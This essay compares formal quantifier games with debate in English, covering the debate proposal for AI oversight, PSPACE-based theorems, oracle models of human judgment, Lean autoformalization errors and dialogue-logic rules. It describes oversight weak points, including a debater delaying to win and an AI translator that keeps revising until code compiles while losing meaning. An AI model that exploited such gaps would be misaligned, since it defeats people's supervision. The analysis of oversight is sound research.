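# How formal quantifier games differ from arguments in natural language

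## What is a quantifier game, and why was debate compared to one?

A quantifier game is a two-player game on a logical formula, in which the players take turns assigning values to the formula's variables. One player sets the variables under "there exists" (∃) and tries to make the formula true. The other sets the variables under "for all" (∀) and tries to make it false. Once every variable has a value, the formula is either true or false, and that decides the winner. Computer scientists use these games to measure how hard problems are, because working out who wins when both players play their best is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory.

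In 2018 the games were put to a second use. *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue as a way to supervise AI on tasks where a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, and each debater's only aim is to win. The proposal rests on the central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

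Irving and colleagues acknowledged that it is an empirical question whether that holds for people judging arguments in English. But they also had a mathematical reason for hope. If a simple mechanical judge replaces the human, debate becomes a quantifier game, and complexity theorists had already proved a good deal about such games.

### One formula, two games

A small formula is enough to show how such a game goes:

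F = (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z ∨ y)

Each of x, y and z is either true or false. The sign ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so F is true when all three bracketed clauses are true. This means that at least one of x and y is true, that if y is true then so is z, and that if x and z are both true then so is y. Of the eight ways to assign values to the variables, three make F true: all three variables true, only x true, or only y and z true.

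In the game ∃x∀y∃z F, Alice plays ∃ and Bob plays ∀. They move in the order of the quantifiers, so Alice sets x, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z. If Alice sets x false, the first clause depends only on y, and Bob wins by setting y false, whatever value Alice gives z. She should therefore set x true, which satisfies the first clause and leaves (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬z ∨ y). This holds exactly when y and z have the same value, so Alice wins by giving z the value Bob gave y.

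Moving one quantifier gives the game ∃x∃z∀y F, in which Alice sets both x and z before Bob sets y. (Quantifiers need not alternate. According to lecture notes from UMass, one player may move twice in a row, or dummy variables can fill the gap.) Alice still needs z to match y, but now she must choose z first. If she plays x true and z true, Bob sets y false and the third clause fails. If she plays x true and z false, Bob sets y true and the second clause fails. If she plays x false, Bob wins by setting y false, as before, so all four of her openings lose.

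Both games use the same formula F, and the same three assignments make it true. Alice lost only the chance to see Bob's move before choosing z. East Carolina University's *PSPACE-Complete Problems* gives an even smaller example, a formula on two variables that is true when x and y differ. The player who wants the formula to be true can win by picking the opposite value if she chooses y after x, but she cannot win if she must choose y first.

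A winning strategy in such a game is a rule for responding, like "set x true, then copy y into z". The statement ∃x∀y∃z F is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, so working out whether she has one also settles whether the statement is true. Course notes from Boston University explain this equivalence for formulas of any length.

A single play of the game is much weaker evidence. In the second game, a careless Bob might set y to match z, and Alice would win from a position she should lose. An onlooker can infer the truth from the result of one play only if both sides play optimally, always making the best available move, however hard it is to find.

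### P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP

Anyone can solve F by hand in a few minutes, but the work grows as formulas get longer. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how this work grows with the length of the input.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a list of 300 names quickly, because it has only 44,850 pairs to look up, but nobody knows a method for finding such a list that is significantly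 faster than trying all the groups. F also gives an NP question if Alice sets all three variables. Her proof is the assignment "all true", which anyone can verify by checking three clauses.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question. The class sets no limit on running time, and a program can reuse its memory, so it may run for exponentially many steps. Finding the winner of a quantifier game is a problem in this class. A program can set the first variable to true and work out the rest of the game, then do the same with the variable set to false. For an ∃ variable, the formula must come out true in at least one of the two cases; for a ∀ variable, it must come out true in both. With n variables there can be 2ⁿ completed formulas to check, but the program only has to store the line of play it is exploring.

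NEXP is a still larger class, containing the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. An example is Fortnow's puzzle on a social network with exponentially many members, which is too big to write out and is instead described by a short program that computes whether two given people are friends. A solution might be an exponentially long list of names, which would take exponential time just to read.

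Each of these classes contains the ones before it. The MIT lecture *PSPACE-Complete problems, Complexity as Games* offers a way to remember most of the order. P captures short zero-player games such as Conway's Game of Life, where the problem is to predict how a grid of cells evolves under fixed rules. NP captures many one-player games. For instance, telling whether a player can finish an arbitrary level of a generalised Super Mario is NP-hard. PSPACE captures two-player games of perfect information, in which each player sees every earlier move and everything else that affects the result.

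Deciding quantifier games is PSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for quantifier games would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. The result concerns formulas of every length, so it implies nothing about F on its own. Similarly, ordinary chess is not PSPACE-complete because its board has a fixed size, while many games on an n × n board are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

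The debate examples reuse the central trick of this translation. A program that runs in a polynomial amount of memory may take exponentially many steps, too many to list. But the claim that it gets from state C to state D within 2ᵏ steps is equivalent to the claim that there exists a halfway state E such that the program gets from C to E within half that number of steps, and from E to D within the other half. Writing out both halves would double the formula at every level, making it exponentially long. The MIT lecture avoids this by adding a "for all" quantifier: there exists an E such that, for every choice of one of the two halves, the claim about the chosen half holds. Each level then adds only a modest amount of text, and after k levels the claim concerns a single step, which is easy to check. A program with s bits of memory has at most about 2ˢ states, so k is roughly s, and the whole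 formula has a length of about s².

In game terms, Alice names a halfway point, Bob says which half he disbelieves, and they repeat until they are arguing over one step.

Nearly everyone in the field expects P and PSPACE to differ, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved it, or the stronger claim that P differs from NP. There were large results on related questions that year. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates algebraic analogues of P and NP, but as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Under that hypothesis, deciding whether some assignment makes a formula of F's kind true, with at most three entries to a clause, takes time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational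 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm beats that bound for every c, though it is still far from polynomial. The comparison with debate depends on the expected gap between P and PSPACE, because if the two were equal, a polynomial-time referee could answer all these questions without debaters.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H. H takes a question q and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". They then ask what such a judge can settle as the debate gets longer.

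With no debaters, H answers the question alone, and the questions it can answer are those in the complexity class P. This is analogous to supervised learning, in which an AI system learns to reproduce answers that people already know how to give. If Alice makes one statement x, the question becomes whether ∃x H(q, x), and the class becomes NP. She may find a solution that H could not have found, as long as H can check it. This is analogous to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a person scores the results.

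If Bob can reply, the question becomes whether ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), and Alice wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further change of speaker adds a level. Among the games on F, ∃x∃y∃z F has the form of an NP question, ∃x∃z∀y F has one change of speaker and the form of a Σ₂P question, and ∃x∀y∃z F has two changes and is one level higher. A debate with a fixed number of rounds stays at a fixed level, but if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of q, debate reaches PSPACE.

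By Theorem 1 of the paper, for any problem L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that a polynomial-length debate, played optimally, gives the right answer to every instance of L.

The proof takes two sentences in the original and leans on a textbook theorem, the PSPACE-completeness result above. Since L is in PSPACE, there are an algorithm H and a polynomial number of rounds n such that the answer to q is "yes" if and only if

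∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

Suppose Alice chooses the even-numbered statements, Bob chooses the odd-numbered ones, and H names the winner. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is "yes", and Bob has one if it is "no", so we can read the answer from who wins under optimal play. The theorem uses a judge chosen to fit the problem and sets no limit on the debaters' computing power.

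This form of debate also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Slides from the University of Washington list the conditions that keep a two-person game of perfect information in that class: positions have polynomial size, each position has a manageable number of next moves, a computer can quickly work out those moves and recognise a win, and the game lasts a polynomial number of moves. A debate before H meets all of these conditions if the debaters write their statements one bit at a time. Irving and colleagues therefore use the equation DEBATE = PSPACE as a heading.

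The judge does not have to read most of what the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE/poly by looking at a number of places in the transcript proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE/poly is a slightly enlarged PSPACE in which the machine also gets a short hint that depends only on the question's length. Doubling that length therefore adds only a constant number of places to read.

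### Counting primes by argument

Irving and colleagues' best illustration is a debate about how many primes there are below a large number x. Testing whether a single number is prime takes polynomial time. Counting the primes is much harder, since an x with n binary digits has around 2ⁿ candidates below it. There are faster methods than testing each candidate, but the 1987 algorithm the paper cites still takes about √x steps, and later algorithms are hardly faster. Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic (2022), in *Computing $\pi(N)$*, matched that speed by elementary means, where earlier combinatorial methods took about x^(2/3) steps. *A Note on Algorithms for Computing $p_n$* (2025) still lists roughly √x as the best available.

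A debate needs only a handful of exchanges. Suppose x = 32 and Alice claims there are 12 primes below it, when there are actually 11. The referee requires her to split her claim into a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 12. She says there are 6 primes below 16 and 6 from 16 to 31. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second.

Alice now has to defend the claim that there are 6 primes between 16 and 31, when there are only 5. She says there are 3 from 16 to 23 and 3 from 24 to 31. Bob challenges the second figure, because only 29 and 31 are prime in that range. Alice then claims 1 prime from 24 to 27 and 2 from 28 to 31, and Bob challenges the first figure, because there are no primes from 24 to 27. She says there are none among 24 and 25 and one among 26 and 27. Bob picks the second pair, and Alice says that 26 is not prime and 27 is. Bob challenges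 27. The referee finds that 27 = 3 × 9, so Alice loses.

Her original figure was wrong by one, and she could never get rid of the error. The parts had to sum to the total, so if the total was false, at least one part was too, and Bob, who knows the true counts, could always find it. If she had opened with 11 and kept to the truth, every number Bob could have steered her towards would have been correct, so telling the truth is her only winning strategy.

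Each round halves the range, so 32 numbers take five rounds. With x = 2¹⁰⁰ there are about 10³⁰ numbers, and the √x methods would need about 10¹⁵ steps, but the debate takes only a hundred rounds. The referee does a hundred additions and one primality test, on the number where the debate ends. It never works out the number of primes itself, and it cannot check 99 of Bob's hundred choices.

This is a quantifier game with large moves instead of single true-or-false values. There exists a pair of counts such that, for all choices of a half, there exists a further pair, and so on. The completeness proof uses the same halving trick. The paper also applies this method to a long simulation, such as a physical system evolving over exponentially many steps. Alice gives the state at the midpoint and at the end, Bob names the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this until one step is left.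 This version requires the simulation to be deterministic.

### From the theorem to arguments in words

Irving and colleagues wanted to explain how a short exchange could stand in for reasoning too large to show anyone. In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would be a large tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, weather and cost. The debate follows one path down the tree, and a debater who switches to a new line of argument, such as proposing Hawaii, admits defeat. The judge sees only that path, but if both sides argued as well as possible, it is evidence about the whole tree.

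"AI Safety via Debate" makes the same point with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but she can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end. The paper suggests viewing AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, as a debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei do not present the complexity arguments as proof that debate works. They call them "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. This caveat is about the debaters, and they are more hopeful about the judge. They take the analogy to show that, at least in theory, debate would be limited by the models' capacity and our ability to train them, not by the supervision. In a later passage on human bias, they read the PSPACE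 argument as a sign that, above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

The proof relies on certain features of the game, each used at a particular step. Most go unmentioned because every quantifier game has them.

| Feature | What it amounts to in the game | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|
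| Fixed legal moves | The formula settles who moves, when, and which values are open to them | In writing the debate as ∃x₀∀x₁…∃xₙ₋₁. Changing the order of play on F changes the winner |
| Unambiguous claims | Every statement has one meaning, the same for both players and the referee | In the "if and only if" between the answer to q and the truth of the formula. "Six primes from 16 to 31" is one definite claim |
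| A cheap terminal check | At the terminal position, where play stops, the referee can decide the winner in polynomial time | In the choice of H. For the primes, the last check is whether 27 is prime |
| An error-free referee | H returns the correct value for every completed line of play | In treating H's output as the truth about the end of the game, from which the value of every earlier position follows |
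| Perfect information | Each player sees all earlier moves and everything else that bears on the result | In letting each move depend on the moves before it. Alice wins ∃x∀y∃z F by copying a y that she can see |
| Optimal play | Each side makes the best move available, whatever it costs to find | In the last step, from "Alice has a winning strategy" to "Alice wins", so that the winner's identity gives the answer |

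## Can a question in ordinary language be given the referee the theorem needs?

Theorem 1 starts with a problem and then supplies a judge to suit it. People who want to use debate start with the judge, because human judgment is what they have, and they bring it one question after another. The order matters here, as it did in the two games on F. Irving and colleagues proved a statement of this form:

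for every problem L in PSPACE, there exists a judge H such that optimal debate before H decides L.

A single judge for all these problems would require a stronger statement:

there exists a judge H such that, for every problem L in PSPACE, optimal debate before H decides L.

For a fixed judge H, let L_H be the set of questions q for which ∃x₀∀x₁…∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1. For any H, optimal debate before H answers "yes" to exactly the questions in L_H, but the game does not guarantee that these are the questions whose true answer is "yes". If H always names Alice the winner, for example, L_H contains every question, so optimal debate answers "yes" even when the true answer is "no".

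Suppose again that Alice and Bob debate the number of primes below 32, but the referee's last test counts 1 as a prime. Alice opens with the usual answer, 11, and splits it into 6 below 16 and 5 from 16 up. Bob challenges the 6. Four rounds later they reach the number 1, the referee calls it prime, and Alice loses because the answer under this test is 12. Both players can play perfectly and the referee can apply its rule without error, but the debate then settles the size of a slightly different set, the primes together with 1.

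Irving and colleagues suggest giving human judges an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A judge who could always follow it would have the right L_H. But people may not be able to follow it on hard questions, and the theorem was supposed to help with that problem.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, compared debate with other ways of supervising AI, using a definition that specifies the order of the quantifiers. He assumes a human who can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and models of unlimited ability. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, there is some strategy the human can follow such that any model that is optimal under the resulting training answers the problem correctly. Under this definition, debate accesses PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination, in which a separate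 copy of a debater can be questioned about that debater's claims, accesses NEXP. A person who knew that the model was optimal could trust its answers but might not be able to check them.

Hubinger's human may follow a different strategy for each problem, and so can in effect run any short program. That makes one human more useful than one fixed H. But someone still has to write the program and know that it decides the right problem.

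### One referee for every formula

A defender of the analogy can go further and argue that the same judge can serve for every problem. Deciding quantifier games is PSPACE-complete, so for every problem L in PSPACE there is a fast translation f that turns each question q into a formula f(q) that is true exactly when q belongs to L. The referee can then be a machine E that evaluates a formula once all its variables are filled in. This gives the order of quantifiers that a human judge needs, because there exists a referee E such that, for every L, there exists a translation f that lets E referee L.

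A person could also easily do E's job. If the completed formula is a long list of clauses joined by "and", it is false only if some clause is false, so Bob can end the game by pointing to a false one. The judge then has to check only that clause, perhaps three true-or-false values long, which hardly anyone would get wrong.

I think this reply fully answers the complaint that people are the wrong kind of judge, but we still need the translation f. The proof that f exists starts from a program that already decides L, given enough time. A student could write that program for counting primes, but when the question is in English, somebody has to write the formula and certify that it is true exactly when the answer to the question is "yes". E cannot help, because it only receives the formula. Two debaters could argue over whether the formula is faithful, but they would be arguing in English before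 a person, which the translation was meant to avoid.

### How often translations miss the meaning

Mathematicians have had the most practice at this kind of translation. Many use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems. The work used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines in 11 days.

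Although Lean rejects faulty proofs, it accepts any statement whose code is well formed, even a faulty one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on what such checks are worth, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is easy to misstate the theorem as saying that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

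Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how common such slips are. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean statements, without proofs. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could test its drafts in Lean and repair them. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked every rejection and confirmed translation errors in 23.8% of the 227 statements.

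One of the errors concerns a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses. In the textbook, the theorem is that such a set contains the identity matrix, and the Lean version looks like a word-for-word copy. However, Mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

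Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent, but it also produced more of these plausible failures. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but weren't accepted rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps revising a statement until it compiles may drop part of its meaning.

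Newer models do far better. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Zhang and colleagues report that more than 94% of the statements compiled, and that a review by other AI models found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 that the judge rejected. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so 4 is a minimum, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, on university mathematics the weak point may now be the certifier rather than the translator. The AI judge gave two essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2, and in one audit pairs of human reviewers agreed on between 75.9% and 91.1% of cases. Lean can prove two formal statements equivalent, as it did for nine pairs that the judge had graded differently, but it cannot compare either statement with the English.

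One difficulty is that a faithful translation is not always a literal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) starts from the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Its faithful Lean version requires the set to be nonempty, which the sentence doesn't state, and the paper treats the version without that condition as an error. The condition is needed because the empty set is compact and a function on it has no maximum. But *FaithformBench* (2026) lists "silent correction", turning an invalid statement into a true one, among the ways a translation can fail. Whether adding "nonempty" is good translation or silent correction depends on what the speaker took for granted. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate label, "not decidable", for cases where reasonable readings of the wording lead to different verdicts on the same translation.

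### The Riemann hypothesis and a bus fare

Sometimes all of this has been settled in advance. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. No human could read the proof, but nobody needed to, because several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", and recommends those qualities in a referee.

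The only player in this game was Alpöge, who supplied the proof. The checkers read all of it, so they didn't need a Bob to point at a weak step. But the referee was the kind Theorem 1 requires.

The first item on the communities' list was to check that the statement itself is correct. This was already done, because the Riemann hypothesis was in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. That vetting needs human judgment, and people had done it slowly, in public, and with no stake in this proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof to fit it to. Two tools later confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly that statement.

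That is a favourable case even in mathematics. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalized, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence because mathematicians already believed the theorem, and many errors in stating it would have made it false and so unprovable. But a proof is much weaker evidence against an error that makes the statement too easy to prove. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had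 not claimed that it did.

Suppose a city council wants to know whether making its buses free would be wise. Someone could propose a formal stand-in, such as the claim that within two years ridership will rise by a fifth and the subsidy will stay under a set sum. Given an agreed model of the city, debaters could argue over that claim under strict rules and a referee could settle it. But choosing the formula is most of the decision. A resident who mainly wants night buses for shift workers would accept the referee but object to the formula, and no library holds a vetted definition of "wise" to compare it with. The council would also lack the indirect check that Axiom had, because nobody would know beforehand whether free buses were wise.

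Many questions fall between these two. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social science project. Much of such a project is ordinary statistics, which a machine can check. But the person who commissions it also has expectations that no one writes down, such as that the agent won't calculate hundreds of subgroup results and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A formal specification that left this out would let a bad paper pass.

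### Letting human judgment define the answer

A theorist can also replace the formula with human judgment in the mathematical model. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the standard methods for checking a powerful prover work only on tasks with precise mathematical definitions. Someone training an AI to do what people want has no such definition. They can ask a person for a verdict, but they cannot inspect the process that produced it.

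The model therefore treats human judgment as an oracle O, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1 in a single step. A machine M, which stands for a set of instructions in plain language, can consult O as often as it likes. The problem L that debate has to solve is then whatever M and O together decide:

q ∈ L if and only if M^O(q) = 1.

In the prime example, L_H could differ from the true answers. Here the true answer is defined as the one M reaches by consulting human verdicts, so there is no independent answer for those verdicts to differ from. The motivating case is a long legal contract, where "correctness is defined by human judgement".

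This assumption buys a good deal. Nobody has to translate the question into logic. If O always gives the same answer to the same question, the halving trick still works on M's computation, and the judge consults O only a fixed number of times, however long that computation was. The result also gives a reason to have two debaters. A classic theorem holds that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker, who may toss coins, of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but it fails once computations can consult an arbitrary black box. Debate survives the change. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since developed single-prover protocols for computations with oracles, so a second debater may not always be necessary.)

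People do not always give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow O to be random. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with an instruction to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Debater A excludes a study and estimates that a human would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If B disputes this, the question goes to a group of human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. A therefore has to predict the raters' judgments, and whether the study is actually flawed matters only through its effect on those judgments.

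The number of judgments does not grow with the length of the review, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would draw about 20 million samples at the disputed step, even if a shift in the raters' probabilities changed the final result by no more than the size of that shift. The theorem also covers only reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. The paper concedes that any real oracle is likely to be flawed, and how far the effects of a few mistaken verdicts would spread is a separate question.

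Irving has since divided the safety question into two, in a way that fits this model. The first question is whether the whole computation, carried out without the debaters' shortcuts and with a human judgment at every branch of an exponentially large tree, would be safe, along with every slightly altered version of it. The second is whether training for debate reproduces the computation or one of those versions. The theorems about oracles bear on the second question. If people are biased in the same direction throughout the tree, the answer to the first may already be no, and a debate that reproduced the tree exactly would reproduce the bias. Irving's example is AI safety research done by AI. Many organisations plan to supervise it with methods like debate, and people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

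Theorists are also limited in what they can achieve while they treat human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues prove that, for problems that break down into subclaims, no protocol that only puts questions to the human can do substantially better than theirs. They conclude that theorists will have to assume something about how human judgment works to get further.

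## What happens when the rules of the argument are themselves open to dispute?

The players of the game on F can't dispute whose turn it is, because the game's definition settles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* defines a logical game by four things: the objects the players may choose from, a function that determines who moves next after any run of choices, and, for each of the two players, the set of runs that count as a win. Rules about legal moves fit this definition too, because an illegal move can count as an immediate loss.

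Real arguments have no such definition. Suppose two residents disagree at a public meeting about whether the city should make its buses free.

| | In the game on F | In the argument about buses |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a move | Setting the next variable to true or false | A statistic, an anecdote, a question, perhaps a joke |
| What counts as an answer | Either value | "It depends what you mean by free" might be an answer or a dodge |
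| What is relevant | The formula and nothing else | One resident thinks drivers' pay is relevant and the other doesn't |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Nobody, since F ends up either true or false | Someone has to lose if the case is evenly balanced |
| Whether a player may withdraw a claim | No | A speaker may give up a figure and keep the conclusion |
| When play ends | After the last variable | When the chair, or everyone's patience, decides |

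People fight over these gaps because each can favour one side. If the evidence makes an accusation 70% likely to be true, the accuser should win a civil case, where "more likely than not" is enough, and lose a criminal one. So a resident who can't show that free buses would be wise may do better by arguing that the other side must show they would be unwise. A quarrel about relevance can help in the same way. It also uses up time, which suits anyone happy for the meeting to end without a decision. Bob has no such option in the game on F because he can't choose its rules.

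If every possible play of a game ends with a win for one player after finitely many moves, then one of the players has a winning strategy. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this fact to show that Bob has a winning strategy whenever Alice has none. If a losing player can get a draw by delaying, neither player may be able to force a win, and the game can then fail to settle a question that has a definite answer.

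Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle. They illustrate this with a long game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to resolve, then plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice was right. The test works because every move brings the game closer to its end or shows that the end is far off. In a natural-language argument, Alice could fill her turns with requests for clarification and seem to have proved her point.

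### Attempts to write the rules

Medieval logicians practised a form of debate called *obligationes*. Two disputants agreed on a statement, usually a false one. One had to answer questions as though it were true, without contradicting himself unnecessarily, and the other tried to force him into a contradiction. The logicians' textbooks contain rules for this, but they derived the rules from principles of sound reasoning, and a teacher could discover new rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore does not count *obligationes* as logical games, though it notes that the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes sees a much closer resemblance between the two.

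Around 1960 the German logician Paul Lorenzen, later joined by Kuno Lorenz, devised dialogue games with a complete set of rules, in which a proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) separates two kinds of rule. Particle rules specify how players may challenge and defend each kind of statement. For example, the challenger chooses which half of "A and B" a player must defend, but the player chooses which half of "A or B" to defend. Structural rules cover the conduct of the game. A player with no legal move loses, each player has a limit on repetitions so that play must end, and the proponent may state a basic fact only if the opponent has already stated it.

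A small change in the structural rules can change the winner. Suppose the thesis is "the bus subsidy will rise or it will not rise". The opponent asks which. The proponent can't say it will rise, because the opponent hasn't said so, so the proponent says it will not. The opponent challenges this by saying it will. The rules allow no defence of a denial, and the proponent can't challenge the opponent's bare statement of fact.

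If players may answer only the latest unanswered challenge, the proponent has no move left and loses. If they may also answer an earlier challenge again, the proponent returns to the first question and says that the subsidy will rise, which is now allowed because the opponent has just said it. The opponent then has no move left, so the proponent wins.

The first rule gives intuitionistic logic, in which "A or B" requires a way to establish one of the two. The second gives classical logic, in which "A or not A" always holds. Both use the same particle rules, so "or" and "not" have the same meaning in each. The two games differ only in whether a player may change an answer after hearing the other side. A proponent who wins by changing an answer looks rather evasive, and a human judge might well punish the same behaviour in a debate. Playing the game cannot settle which rule is right, and mathematicians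 have argued about that for a century.

Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, dealt with withdrawal more directly in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. In his system, each speaker has a "commitment store", a public list of the statements they have taken on. Asserting a statement adds it to the list, and withdrawing it removes it. A speaker who is asked "why?" about a listed statement must give a reason or withdraw it. A referee could keep the list because it depends on what speakers say, not on what they privately believe.

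It is hard to decide what consequences a speaker should face for withdrawing a claim. If there are none, an evasive speaker can drop any claim that becomes embarrassing, but if withdrawal is forbidden, an honest speaker who makes a slip has to keep defending it. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe proposed that the answer depends on the type of dialogue. They distinguished persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and quarrelling, each with its own aims, and described a strict and a permissive form of persuasion that differ in how freely speakers can retract claims.

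This is a sensible way to sort out rules, but the parties can still disagree about which kind of dialogue they are having. At the bus meeting, a drivers' representative might say, "We'll support free fares if you keep the night shifts." This offer is a good move in a negotiation but irrelevant in an inquiry into whether free fares would work. Each side can be following the correct rules for the dialogue it thinks it is having.

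### What does winning show?

In his half of a two-part paper with Krabbe, the logician Wilfrid Hodges took Lorenzen's dialogue games as his example and concluded that games supply helpful metaphors and representations but no real analysis of logical concepts. Krabbe defended Lorenzen's dialogues in the other half.

Part of Hodges's doubt is about what a player achieves by winning, which we need to know if the player's wish to win is supposed to explain something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "Dawkins question", after a similar question Richard Dawkins raised about games in evolutionary biology, and adds that Lorenzen never gave a convincing answer. Lorenzen called the opponent's moves "attacks", for example, but an opponent who asks for just one half of "A and B" acts more like a helpful examiner.

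Lorenzen showed that the rules can be adjusted so that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is a theorem of intuitionistic logic. But if people trust the rules for matching a logic they already accept, the game gives them no independent reason to accept that logic.

Hodges's question has a clear answer for a quantifier game, since Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. Designers of a debate in English similarly want the winner's answer to be right. Without a formula, they can test this only on questions whose answers they already know, and then hope that the same rules work on other questions.

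### Disagreements with no shared procedure

That test assumes that people can agree on what would count as the right answer. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin argues that sometimes they can't. Ordinary argument depends on many shared beliefs and on shared ways of resolving disputes. If two people disagree about which of two baseball players hit more triples last year, they look it up, and someone who rejects the record book in general isn't worth arguing with.

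A deep disagreement comes from a clash between what Fogelin calls framework propositions, which Wittgenstein tended to call rules. Fogelin's examples include abortion and affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. A defender can accept these facts and reply that the prejudice was directed at a group. The two sides then disagree about whether the remedy is owed to individuals or to the group, and more facts about individuals won't settle that. Fogelin argues that bringing such background beliefs into the open and debating them directly won't settle the dispute either, because behind each one is a whole system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement, though he doesn't think such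 disagreements are common.

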